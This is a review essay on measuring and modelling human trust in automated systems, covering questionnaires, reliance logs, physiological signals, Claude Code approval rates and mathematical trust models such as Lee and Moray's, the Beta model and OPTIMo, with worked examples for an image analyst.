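People don't always act on the advice they accept. Frame, Stothart and colleagues (2024), in *Whether to trust*, separate declared trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they act on. They argue that weight of advice captures only an intention. In their three-month pilot of a system for improving sleep, ten adults chose which recommendations to adopt and then had to carry them out at home, which was much harder. Similarly, an analyst could accept the detector's answer on screen but go back to the original image before filing her report, and a log that ends at her click would still record this as reliance.

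How often people check each part of a system can show whether they trust the right parts. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four uncrewed aircraft that identified targets automatically. In one condition, the first aircraft was right 70% of the time and the others were always right. People who had been told this checked the faulty aircraft most, but they also checked the three perfect aircraft more often than people did when all four were perfect. An acceptance rate for the whole fleet would have hidden these differences between aircraft.

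A trainer should also measure trust in the detector's positive and negative answers separately. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a machine raises an alarm, from reliance in a narrower sense, which is doing nothing when it raises none. False alarms and misses appear to affect these behaviours separately. If the detector keeps reporting vehicles that aren't there, the analyst may start to doubt its positive answers but still accept "nothing here" without checking. If most images contain no vehicles, her overall acceptance rate could stay high despite that doubt.

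### Why behaviour changes when trust doesn't

Workload, skill and stakes all affect how much someone should use a machine of a given reliability. Under the break-even rule from Bansal and colleagues, a person should require higher reliability before relying on a machine when they are more accurate themselves or when an error would cause a greater loss, and lower reliability when working alone takes more effort.

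Suppose the analyst believes throughout that the detector is right 85% of the time, and a right answer always earns 10 points.

| Situation | Her accuracy | Cost of effort | Loss from an error | Break-even reliability | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 90% | 1 | 40 | 0.88 | Work alone |
| Busy day | 90% | 4 | 40 | 0.82 | Rely on the detector |
| Busy day, serious consequences | 90% | 4 | 190 | 0.88 | Work alone |
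| Ordinary day, early in her training | 60% | 1 | 40 | 0.58 | Rely on the detector |

Her opinion of the detector is the same in every row, but anyone who inferred her trust from the log would conclude that it rose sharply on the busy day and fell sharply when the stakes went up.

People don't follow the rule exactly, but research finds the same influences. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists trust, task difficulty, the machine's accuracy and prior experience with it as causes of dependence on automation that is always present. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes that trust affects dependence only if the person has a clear choice and faces some risk. Training exercises often lack both, so a trainer who wants to learn about trust from behaviour should let people refuse the machine's help and make errors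 have consequences for them.

### How closely trust and reliance go together

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in a machine and their dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence as reliability improved.

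Some individual studies find a moderate relationship between trust and behavior. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with the help of an AI system and could look at its advice, its explanation and the underlying evidence. Trust correlated at 0.425 with following the advice and at −0.29 with using the evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A correlation of 0.425 accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in following the advice. If both measures followed a bell curve, the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants would be the one who followed the AI more often in about 64% of pairs. This is better than chance but a poor basis for deciding which trainee relies too much on the AI.

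A general tendency to trust is even less useful for predicting behaviour. McGrath and colleagues found that people's tendency to trust machines predicted how highly they rated an AI that had performed well (correlations of 0.41 to 0.67). But *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that such traits did not predict reliance in earlier studies.

People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. They thought the experts knew more, but social barriers made the experts harder to approach. This pattern is plausible, but the study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

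These are mostly comparisons between people, and part of the weakness may come from people using rating scales differently, so that one person's 5 is another's 6. Tracking changes within one person avoids that problem, and the experiments on reliability suggest that trust and reliance at least move in the same direction when the machine improves. A trainer would still be unwise to substitute one for the other. As Raees and Papangelis point out, someone may put great trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

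### Approval rates in a coding agent

The largest body of data on how people supervise a machine over time comes from Claude Code, a program by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs computer code for its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the program act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%.

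Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", and trust may well be part of it. But the program's default setting at the time required users to approve every action, so some of the rise may come from people finding and changing that setting. The users with the most sessions are also those who chose to keep using the program. People who disliked it presumably left, which would raise the approval rate among those who remained even if nobody's opinion had changed. The program also improved over the same months, so greater trust may have been deserved.

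Experienced users interrupted the program in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. If approving less means more trust and interrupting more means less trust, experienced users seem to trust the program both more and less than beginners do. Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners who approve each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the program run and step in when something goes wrong.

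That seems right, and it makes an intervention rate hard to interpret without knowing how else the person can object. The rate also depends on how often the machine makes mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the program's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People whose trust stayed the same would still intervene less in a program that made fewer mistakes.

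Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), so even clicking "approve" may be little more than a habit.

These rates therefore measure how much freedom people give the program. To use them as evidence of trust, Anthropic would have to ask the same users what they expected of the program. It could judge whether that freedom was appropriate only if it knew how many of the unreviewed actions were wrong.

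### Gaze, sweat and brain recordings

Body signals appeal to researchers because instruments can record them while people keep working. This is especially useful in places like a cockpit, where answering questions is inconvenient and possibly dangerous.

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. Someone who trusts a machine is expected to watch it less. Scielzo and Lin report that the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, assessed trust from eye tracking and from how pilots used the interface to an AI pilot. They also report that Gibbs and colleagues (2024) combined operators' gaze patterns and trust ratings to build a preliminary model that could classify trust. The ratings came from an earlier experiment in which people controlled drones in a civilian search and rescue task, which is quite unlike air combat.

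A model that learns to reproduce trust ratings will copy any bias in them, even if it uses gaze, which Scielzo and Lin call an objective indicator. Gaze also depends on what else needs looking at. In half of Scielzo and Lin's missions, fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. Someone who looked away from the tablet then may have been avoiding a boat, with no change in their trust in what the tablet showed.

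Skin conductance measures how easily a tiny electric current passes across the skin, which depends on sweat. People sweat more when they are aroused, so conductance may jump when the machine makes an unexpected error. It may also jump in response to a loud noise, a difficult image or the thought of a supervisor watching, so the trainer has to work out the cause from the timing.

Scielzo and Lin tried to record skin conductance and pulse with a wristband. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless connection, and the experimenters lost more data through their own mistakes, so only the pilots' heart rates were usable. Heart rates within 30 seconds of learning the result of a decision differed from heart rates at other times by about 0.07 standard deviations, a tiny but statistically significant difference. Because the comparison combined good and bad news, it cannot separate rising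 trust from falling trust and shows at most that pilots' heart rate changes slightly after feedback.

Researchers record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and average the electrical response to many similar events. When people see someone else make an error, the average shows a characteristic dip followed by a rise. De Visser and colleagues report that these responses also appear when people watch an algorithm, and that they differ between a highly reliable algorithm and an unreliable one. The participants only judged the algorithm's work and had no task of their own. The response probably depends on noticing the error, so it would be missing in the most worrying case, where the analyst trusts the detector so much that she doesn't see its mistakes. The method is also poorly suited to tracking trust from one image to the next, because a clear average requires many events.

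Researchers need to check all these signals against ratings from the same person before interpreting them, so measuring the signals is an expensive addition to asking people.

### A minimum set for the analyst

Questions and choices are enough to measure the analyst's trust in her image detector. The following measures cover her attitude, expectations and behaviour without taking much of her time.

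| Measure | How to take it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and distrust | All 12 Jian statements, as two separate scores | Before the first session and after the last |
| Short trust rating | The three statements from McGrath and colleagues | End of every session, and just before and after each retraining |
| Expected accuracy | How many of 100 daylight images, and of 100 night images, the detector will get right | Together with the short rating |
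| Everyday choices | An automatic log of acceptance, override, checking and review time, with the number of images per hour | Every image |
| Choices against the truth | Her own answer, then the advice, then her final answer, on images with known labels | Once for each version of the detector |

The questions at the end of a session are three ratings and two estimates, which should take under a minute to answer. On the full scale, the trainer should keep the familiarity statement so that the results can be compared with other studies, but should also calculate the trust score without it. It is best to choose one questionnaire before the course starts, because two questionnaires can give conflicting results for the same training.

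The test against known labels takes the most time. Testing the analyst with the 95% detector requires about 220 images, which would take nearly two hours at 30 seconds each. The trainer could shorten the test by filling it with images that the detector gets wrong. But the analyst may notice that the detector is suddenly much less accurate, and the test would then lower the trust it was meant to measure.

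A log of a person's choices is useful mainly in combination with her own estimates of the machine's accuracy. Suppose she says every week that she expects an image detector to get 60 of 100 night images right, but her acceptance of its night answers climbs from 50% to 80%. If the log also shows that she now handles twice as many images per hour, the trainer should look at her workload before trying to change her opinion of the detector.

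## Predicting trust from the machine's record of success and failure

Trust ratings interrupt the analyst's work, so a trainer can't ask for one after every image. But the software can log whether the detector was right each time, and a mathematical model can use that log to estimate her trust between ratings. Before a course starts, the same model can forecast how far her trust will lag behind the detector's accuracy as it improves.

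### Lee and Moray's time-series model

Lee and Moray published the model that later ones usually compete with in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* recounts. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, add that each participant rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. They give the model as

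*T*(*t*) = *φ*<sub>1</sub>*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*<sub>1</sub>*P*(*t*) + *A*<sub>1</sub>*φ*<sub>2</sub>*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*<sub>2</sub>*F*(*t*) + *A*<sub>2</sub>*φ*<sub>3</sub>*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

Here *T*(*t*) is trust on trial *t*, *P* is the plant's performance (its output divided by its input), *F* is the occurrence of a fault, and *a* is random noise. *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the weights of performance and faults. *φ*<sub>1</sub> is the share of the last trial's trust that carries over, and *φ*<sub>2</sub> and *φ*<sub>3</sub> set how much the last trial's performance and faults still affect trust.

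Suppose 70% of trust carries over from one trial to the next, a fault takes 2 points off the rating, and *φ*<sub>3</sub> is zero. The person's trust is then 2 points lower on the trial with the fault, and 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 points lower on the next three trials. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also found that the effects of faults spread over several trials in experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant.

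Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing in the model justifies adding these influences together, and that anyone who applies it to another task has to redefine performance and faults. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, note that Lee and Moray told participants they would "assess the plant's performance" on four criteria, one of which was trust. This may have led participants to tie their trust ratings to performance more closely than they otherwise would have.

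### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built their model to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments:

- Trust depends heavily on what it was a moment before.
- Failures usually change trust more than successes do.
- Trust settles down as a person keeps working with the same machine.

They represent trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. In this model, *α* is a running total of good experience with the machine and *β* is a running total of bad experience. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

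predicted trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Each success adds a weight *w*<sub>s</sub> to *α*, and each failure adds a weight *w*<sub>f</sub> to *β*. The starting values, *α*<sub>0</sub> and *β*<sub>0</sub>, represent the person's attitude before the first task.

Suppose the analyst has an *α* of 100 and a *β* of 50, so her predicted trust is 100/150, or 0.67. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With those weights, a success raises her predicted trust to 120/170, or 0.71, and a failure lowers it to 100/200, or 0.50.

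The failure lowers her trust by 17 points and the success raises it by only 4, which reproduces the second regularity. For someone with very little trust, a success has a larger effect than a failure. If *α* starts at 30 and *β* at 120, a success raises trust from 0.20 to 0.29, while a failure lowers it only to 0.15.

Trust stabilizes because *α* and *β* keep growing. When the analyst's *α* is 1,000 and her *β* is 500, her trust is still 0.67, but a failure lowers it only to 0.65.

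If the machine's reliability *r* never changes, predicted trust approaches

*r**w*<sub>s</sub> / (*r**w*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *r*)*w*<sub>f</sub>)

For a 90% reliable machine, trust settles at 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. If trust of 0.78 means that the person expects 78% of answers to be right, the model predicts undertrust that more experience won't correct. The same happens with any imperfect machine as long as failures weigh more than successes. At 70% reliability, for example, trust settles at 0.48.

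A trust rating may also reflect how badly errors affect the person, so it is safer not to treat a steady rating as evidence that trust is accurate.

### Fitting the model to one person

The model describes each person with the two starting values and the two weights. A newcomer rates their trust after every task in a short training session and only occasionally after that. Guo and Yang use a scale from 0 to 1, so a trainer with ratings from 1 to 7 could convert them by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, which turns a 5 into 0.67.

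Ten ratings are too few to pin down four numbers, so Guo and Yang also use the records of people who have already worked with the machine. They fit the model to each of those people separately and note how common each value is. For the newcomer, they choose the four numbers *θ* that maximise

Σ log Beta(*t*<sub>i</sub>; *α*<sub>i</sub>, *β*<sub>i</sub>) + log *P*(*θ*)

The first term measures how well the numbers fit the newcomer's own ratings *t*<sub>i</sub>. The second measures how common such numbers were among earlier people. The numbers are fitted again after each new rating.

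Predictions of trust will be poorest for a trainer's first class, because there is no data from earlier classes to learn from. In co-training, predictions for the second class can also be less accurate, because the first class may have worked with a worse version of the machine.

### The test on 39 people

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 people. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images, but could see the display for only one task at a time. An automatic detector, set to be 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, reported whether there was a threat. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

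Guo and Yang's Beta model predicted each person's trust from the detector's record, the data of the other 38 people, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its root mean square error, an average that gives large misses more weight, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Guo and Yang had altered both rival models to use only performance data, whereas OPTIMo normally also uses the person's interventions. The result therefore shows that the Beta model makes better use of a performance record, but not that it outperforms OPTIMo in its original form.

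They didn't report how well a trainer would predict trust by assuming it hadn't changed since the person last reported it. This simple guess might have been hard to beat, since most participants' trust settled down after the early trials.

Asking for ratings less often made the predictions worse, but not dramatically.

| Ratings after the first ten trials | Average error |
|---|---|
| Every 2 trials | 0.059 |
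| Every 5 trials | 0.064 |
| Every 10 trials | 0.072 |
| Every 25 trials | 0.085 |

With 25 trials between ratings, each person gave only three more ratings in the remaining 90 trials. Raising the number of initial ratings from 10 to 40 helped less, cutting the error only from 0.072 to 0.068, so a trainer who can collect 30 extra ratings should spread them over the course.

Guo and Yang also sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" reported trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. One of the two measures used for sorting was the model's own prediction error, so "oscillator" partly means someone whose trust the model can't predict. A good record does almost nothing to raise a disbeliever's trust, so the trainer would do better to ask why the person distrusts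 the machine.

### Why the model fails when the machine improves

The Beta model assumes that the machine's ability is constant. Guo and Yang list this as a limitation and call for tests with machines that learn.

Suppose the analyst starts again with an *α* of 100 and a *β* of 50. The early detector gets 35 of her first 50 images right, which brings both totals to 800 and her predicted trust to 0.50. After the retraining, the detector gets 95 of the next 100 images right. This raises *α* to 2,700 and *β* to 1,050, so her predicted trust rises to 0.72, still below the long-run value of 0.88 for a 95% reliable detector.

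That gap would close very slowly, with her trust reaching 0.80 about 270 images after the retraining and 0.85 after about 770. If her trust equalled the reliability she expected, it would take about 7,600 images to reach the break-even reliability of 0.88.

The model also predicts a narrower range of ratings as its error grows, because the spread of a Beta distribution shrinks as its totals increase. After these 150 images, it predicts that her ratings will vary around 0.72 with a standard deviation of less than 0.01.

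Lee and Moray's model doesn't have this problem. As long as *φ*<sub>1</sub> is between 0 and 1, the influence of an old trial fades at the same rate however much experience the person has. Guo and Yang suggest that their model did better in the test partly because it captures how trust settles down. This feature is a weakness if the machine changes after trust has settled.

### Adding a forgetting factor

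A forgetting factor makes recent outcomes count for more. It multiplies both totals by a constant *γ* between 0 and 1 before each update. After a success, the new *α* is *γα* + *w*<sub>s</sub> and the new *β* is *γβ*. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) uses this kind of update for trust between networked machines. With a *γ* of 0.95, an outcome loses half its weight after about 14 more images.

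The table below repeats the analyst's example with three values of *γ*, assuming the detector's errors are evenly spread. In the last row there is no gradual forgetting, but the analyst keeps only a tenth of each total at retraining.

| Forgetting | After 50 images at 70% | After 20 more at 95% | After 100 more at 95% | After one further error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*γ* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
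| *γ* = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| *γ* = 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reset at retraining | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

With a *γ* of 0.95, trust reaches 0.72 after 20 images instead of 100, but it never settles. An error after 150 images still lowers it by about 10 points, and an error after 1,000 will lower it by about as much. A reset lets trust rise quickly with less instability, but it describes the analyst only if she knows about the retraining and discounts what she saw before it.

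The forgetting factor removes the lag, but it shrinks good and bad experience alike, so the long-run average stays at roughly 0.88 and the undertrust persists.

*γ* describes how the person behaves, so a trainer has to estimate it from ratings. A retraining is a good opportunity to do so, because twenty images later the model predicts trust of 0.58 without forgetting and 0.72 with a *γ* of 0.95. That difference is about twice the model's average error in the drone test, so ratings from a whole class would probably show which prediction is closer.

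*Adjust for Trust* tests simpler estimates of trust that also give more weight to recent outcomes. One is the AI's accuracy over its last five answers, which each error among them lowers by 20 percentage points.

*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) tested a Beta model with a forgetting factor on a robot arm that carried tiles past an obstacle. The model updated predicted trust at each of 20 steps within a task, using a continuous score of the robot's performance. Over five test runs, its average error was about 4.6 points out of 100, compared with 12.3 for the paper's own version of Guo and Yang's model.

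This is weak evidence for forgetting. The study had one participant, a 25-year-old man who had worked with robots, and the robot's way of working never changed. The two models also scored performance differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the forgetting factor.

### Newer models and people who don't update

Several recent models allow the machine's performance to vary. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd-coloured circles alongside a software searcher, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of those it had found. The searcher's colour indicated its capability. One group worked with all three capability levels in quick succession, and the other worked with each for 21 trials before moving to the next.

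A time-series model that included past trust predicted the next rating better than a model that used only the searcher's current capability. The error fell from 0.097 to 0.067 in the group with rapid changes and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the other group. But when the time-series model fitted to the group with rapid changes was applied to the other group, its error was 0.067, slightly worse than the simpler model's 0.062. Trainers therefore have reason to be wary of a model fitted to data from a different schedule of changes. Each colour of searcher kept the same capability, so participants were learning about three fixed searchers rather than watching one improve.

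Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, return to a linear model like Lee and Moray's, but with separate coefficients for good and poor performance. In its simplest form, trust at the next step is

*T*[*k* + 1] = *A**T*[*k*] + *B**P*[*k*] + *G**w*

where *P* is performance and *w* stands for conditions in the environment. *A*, *B* and *G* take one set of values when performance is below a threshold and another when it is at or above it, so trust can fall quickly and recover slowly. Near the ends of the scale, the effect of performance tapers off, which keeps predicted trust within bounds.

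Williams and colleagues fitted the model to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. They grouped people with similar coefficients so that a group's coefficients could be used for a new person, who would then need to give fewer ratings. Because the influence of past trust fades in this model, it could track trust in a machine that improves. But the study didn't include an improving machine, and the robots' performance depended partly on a setting that the supervisor chose.

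All these models adjust trust after every outcome, but people's reported trust often stays the same. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) re-analysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then reported how likely it was to be right in future. The report didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

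On average, people's reported trust changed by about half as much as a Beta model with equal weights for success and failure predicts. Among only the reports that changed, Biswas and colleagues found that the change was 95% of the predicted amount. The average therefore combines many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed by about the predicted amount. People who did not move the slider may have kept the same belief, or they may have changed it slightly and not bothered to report it.

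Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models, some with forgetting and some with a sudden change of regime. A model with no updating fitted best in 233 of 656 ten-trial sequences. Among the models with updating, the one that most often fitted best treats successes and failures differently, as Guo and Yang's does.

But ten trials are too few to identify a forgetting factor. When Biswas and colleagues simulated people whose beliefs followed a forgetting model, their method selected that model as the best only 4% of the time. A trainer who wants to know how quickly a particular analyst forgets will need a much longer record.

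### What the record leaves out

The best support for predicting trust from performance comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which combined studies of what affects trust in robots. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, reports these correlations with trust:

| Influence | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 |
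| Robot's other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 |
| Person's ability | 0.27 |
| Team | 0.27 |
| Person's characteristics, such as propensity to trust | 0.22 |
| Task | 0.17 |

Performance has the strongest relationship with trust, but a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation. (Kalluri gives the number of studies as 69 in one place and 142 in another. The larger number is the sum of the counts for the six categories, so it may include some studies more than once.)

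A person can also come to trust a machine more when its record hasn't improved. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes a study in which professional dancers who worked with an unpredictable robot gradually came to trust it as they learned to anticipate its patterns. An analyst who learns which images the detector tends to get wrong might also come to trust it more, but that change wouldn't show up in a log of right and wrong answers.

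People also hear about a machine from one another. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams by updating a person's *α* and *β* when a teammate reports how much they trust a robot. It assumes that these reports are truthful.

### A simulation of whole teams

Kalluri's simulation includes influences that the Beta model omits, such as how often robots communicate and how experienced people are. Simulated people and robots share a workspace and take on tasks, at which they succeed or fail. Each person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changes with what they see and what the robots communicate.

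To validate the simulation, Kalluri varied eight influences one at a time and compared their correlations with trust to those in the meta-analysis. Four of the eight fell within the meta-analysis's margins of error. The correlation for reliability was close, at 0.59 against 0.60, but the one for a person's length of experience was much lower, at 0.06 against 0.22. The simulation ranked the influences in roughly the same order as the meta-analysis.

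However, Kalluri used the same meta-analysis to set how fast trust rises and falls, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match with independent data would be. Matching these correlations is also little evidence that the model can predict how trust changes over time, which is what a trainer needs. Kalluri acknowledges that the validation can't fully test the shape of trust curves, and that the robots' abilities are fixed.

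The least reliable robots ended up with the most trust, mostly because people started out trusting them more. Average trust rose by only 3 points, from 70 to 73, with robots that were 40% reliable, and by about 18 points, from 20 to 38, with robots that were 90% reliable. Kalluri nevertheless takes the result as a warning that working with unreliable machines can inflate trust.

Trust rose even for robots that fail more often than they succeed, which is still odd. With weights of 20 for success and 50 for failure, the Beta model predicts that trust in a 40% reliable machine will eventually settle at 0.21. The simulated people must be gaining trust from something other than success, probably the robots' communication. The validation does not show that real people would stay so trusting after so many failures.

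Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, call models like this "offline" because they run on values the designer sets in advance. Online models also use data from the actual work, as the Beta model does when it takes in new ratings. Offline models are useful for choosing between designs before anyone builds them, but their recommendations still need testing on people.

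Hussein and colleagues describe Clare's offline model, which simulated operators supervising several uncrewed vehicles. The model predicted that operators would do better if they expected the system to perform better. To raise their expectations, Clare showed real operators a graph comparing their progress with that of high performers. This didn't work, and Clare thought the comparison had probably frustrated people and lowered their expectations instead.

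## Inferring trust from what the person does

The Beta model makes the same forecast for two analysts who have seen the same results and given the same ratings, even if one has begun to override the detector on every other image. Her choices are evidence about her trust, and the software already records them. Hussein and colleagues point out that estimating trust from choices like these doesn't interrupt the person making them.

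Because reliance can differ from trust, researchers usually treat trust as a hidden state, a quantity they cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour.

### A worked example with two states

The simplest hidden-state model allows the analyst's trust only two values, high and low. The trainer keeps a running estimate, *b*, of the chance that it is high. The model needs three sets of numbers:

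- **The starting estimate.** Suppose *b* is 0.60.
- **The chance of each action in each state.** The analyst relies on the detector 90% of the time when her trust is high and 50% of the time when it is low, so she overrides it 10% and 50% of the time.
- **The chance of moving between states after each event.** A success turns low trust into high trust 20% of the time and never lowers high trust. A failure has its own chances.

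The analyst now overrides the detector. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

*b*′ = *b* × P(override | high) / [*b* × P(override | high) + (1 − *b*) × P(override | low)]

The chance of high trust falls to 0.23, which is 0.60 × 0.10 divided by (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50), or 0.06/0.26. She then learns that the detector was right, so the model adds a fifth of the remaining 0.77, which raises the estimate to 0.38. The model starts the next image with this estimate and predicts a 65% chance that she will rely on the detector.

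If she had accepted the answer instead, the estimate would have risen only from 0.60 to 0.73 before she learned the outcome. People with low trust are five times as likely to override an answer as people with high trust, who are only 1.8 times as likely to accept one as people with low trust. Ignoring outcomes, it therefore takes three acceptances to offset one override.

In practice, nobody knows the 90% and the 50% beforehand, so software searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Researchers have used the same approach to estimate the effect of repair messages. But a fit to choices alone finds only two patterns of behaviour, one with more reliance than the other, and these could just as well reflect busy and quiet days as high and low trust. The trainer needs at least some trust ratings to check that the label "high trust" is correct.

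How often a person checks on a machine can help indicate trust, as overrides can. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) describe a supervisor who checks on a robot less often as trust rises, and who stops it sooner when trust is low and its behaviour is surprising. Their robot plans its actions using how likely the supervisor is to check on it or stop it. They assume that trust alone determines how often the supervisor checks, which seems unrealistic for anyone whose workload varies.

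### OPTIMo

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek of McGill University introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. It replaces the two states with a continuous scale from 0 to 1, which the software divides into 300 steps, and calculates the probability of each trust level. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) gives the full model and updated results from its test.

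OPTIMo has five inputs:

- how well the robot is performing, judged by how often its own software fails
- whether the person is intervening
- whether something unrelated to trust, such as a change of task, could explain an intervention
- button presses by which the person reports that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same
- occasional trust ratings

A dynamic Bayesian network connects them. This is a diagram of which quantities influence which others, repeated for each moment in time. Performance influences trust, and trust influences interventions, button presses and ratings. At each step, the model first predicts how trust has moved:

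expected *t*<sub>k</sub> = *t*<sub>k−1</sub> + *ω*<sub>b</sub> + *ω*<sub>p</sub>*p*<sub>k</sub> + *ω*<sub>d</sub>(*p*<sub>k</sub> − *p*<sub>k−1</sub>)

Here *t* is trust, *p* is performance and the three *ω* values are personal weights. The model then discards levels of trust that don't fit what the person did. Its formula for the chance of an intervention is

P(intervention) = *S*(*v*<sub>b</sub> + *v*<sub>t</sub>*t*<sub>k</sub> + *v*<sub>d</sub>(*t*<sub>k</sub> − *t*<sub>k−1</sub>) + *v*<sub>e</sub>*e*<sub>k</sub>)

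where *S* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *e* is 1 if there is an outside cause and 0 otherwise. The *v* values are further personal weights, which cover a general tendency to interfere, the level of trust, a recent change in trust and the outside cause.

For one participant, predicted trust rose by 0.0064 in every three seconds of good performance. It fell by 0.0118 in the first three seconds of a failure and by 0.0089 in every three seconds after that. Nine seconds of failure would therefore lower predicted trust by about 0.03, and regaining that would take about 14 seconds of good performance.

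These steps don't shrink with experience, so OPTIMo can respond to a retrained machine as quickly after 1,000 tasks as after ten, which the Beta model can't do. But nothing makes predicted trust settle. For this participant, gains and losses balance when the robot's software works 58% of the time. If it worked a steady 70% of the time, performance alone would raise predicted trust from 0.5 almost to its maximum in about 14 minutes, and only the participant's reactions could keep the estimate lower.

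In the test, 21 people supervised a simulated drone that steered itself along roads, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over with a gamepad, and were prompted every five to ten seconds to report changes in their trust. They also rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. Xu found that the ratings were much more closely related to how often people intervened than to how often the drone's software failed, which is the best argument for inferring trust from behaviour.

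Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and predicted the ratings in the last five. The average error was 0.12 when the model updated once per session and 0.16 when it updated every three seconds. Lee and Moray's model, fitted to each person in the same way, had an error of 0.27 at best. But a single version of their model for all participants reached 0.14. (It also used a measure of how often the drone lost sight of its target, which a robot would not normally have during real work.)

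OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only 7 of the 21 people, although having just five ratings per person made significance hard to reach. The sum of the button presses correlated significantly with the ratings for 8. OPTIMo also used the button presses, so the test can't show how well it would infer trust from interventions alone.

### Instance-based learning

OPTIMo infers a person's level of trust but does not explain how the person arrived at it. Instance-based learning theory, which Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere set out in 2003, holds that people choose by recalling similar past cases and picking the option that turned out best in them.

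Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, define an instance as a situation, a choice and an outcome. For the analyst, an instance might be a night image, a decision to accept the detector's answer, and the discovery that the answer was wrong. How easily an instance comes to mind depends on its activation:

*A* = ln Σ *t*<sub>j</sub><sup>−*d*</sup> + noise

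where *t*<sub>j</sub> is the time since each occasion on which the person met that instance and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Instances that resemble the present situation get extra weight. The expected outcome is then a blend of the remembered outcomes, in which the easiest to recall count most.

Suppose the detector was right on the most recent night image but wrong on the night images from 4 and 25 images ago. With a decay of 0.5, the three memories have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If the chance of recall is proportional to these weights, the analyst expects the detector to be right 59% of the time at night (1/1.7), though it was right on only one of the three images.

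Old experience therefore fades without a separate forgetting factor. After 50 images from the 70% detector and 20 from the 95% one, the same calculation gives an expectation of 0.82, compared with 0.77 from a plain tally. The theory also lets the analyst have different expectations for day and night, which a single trust score can't represent.

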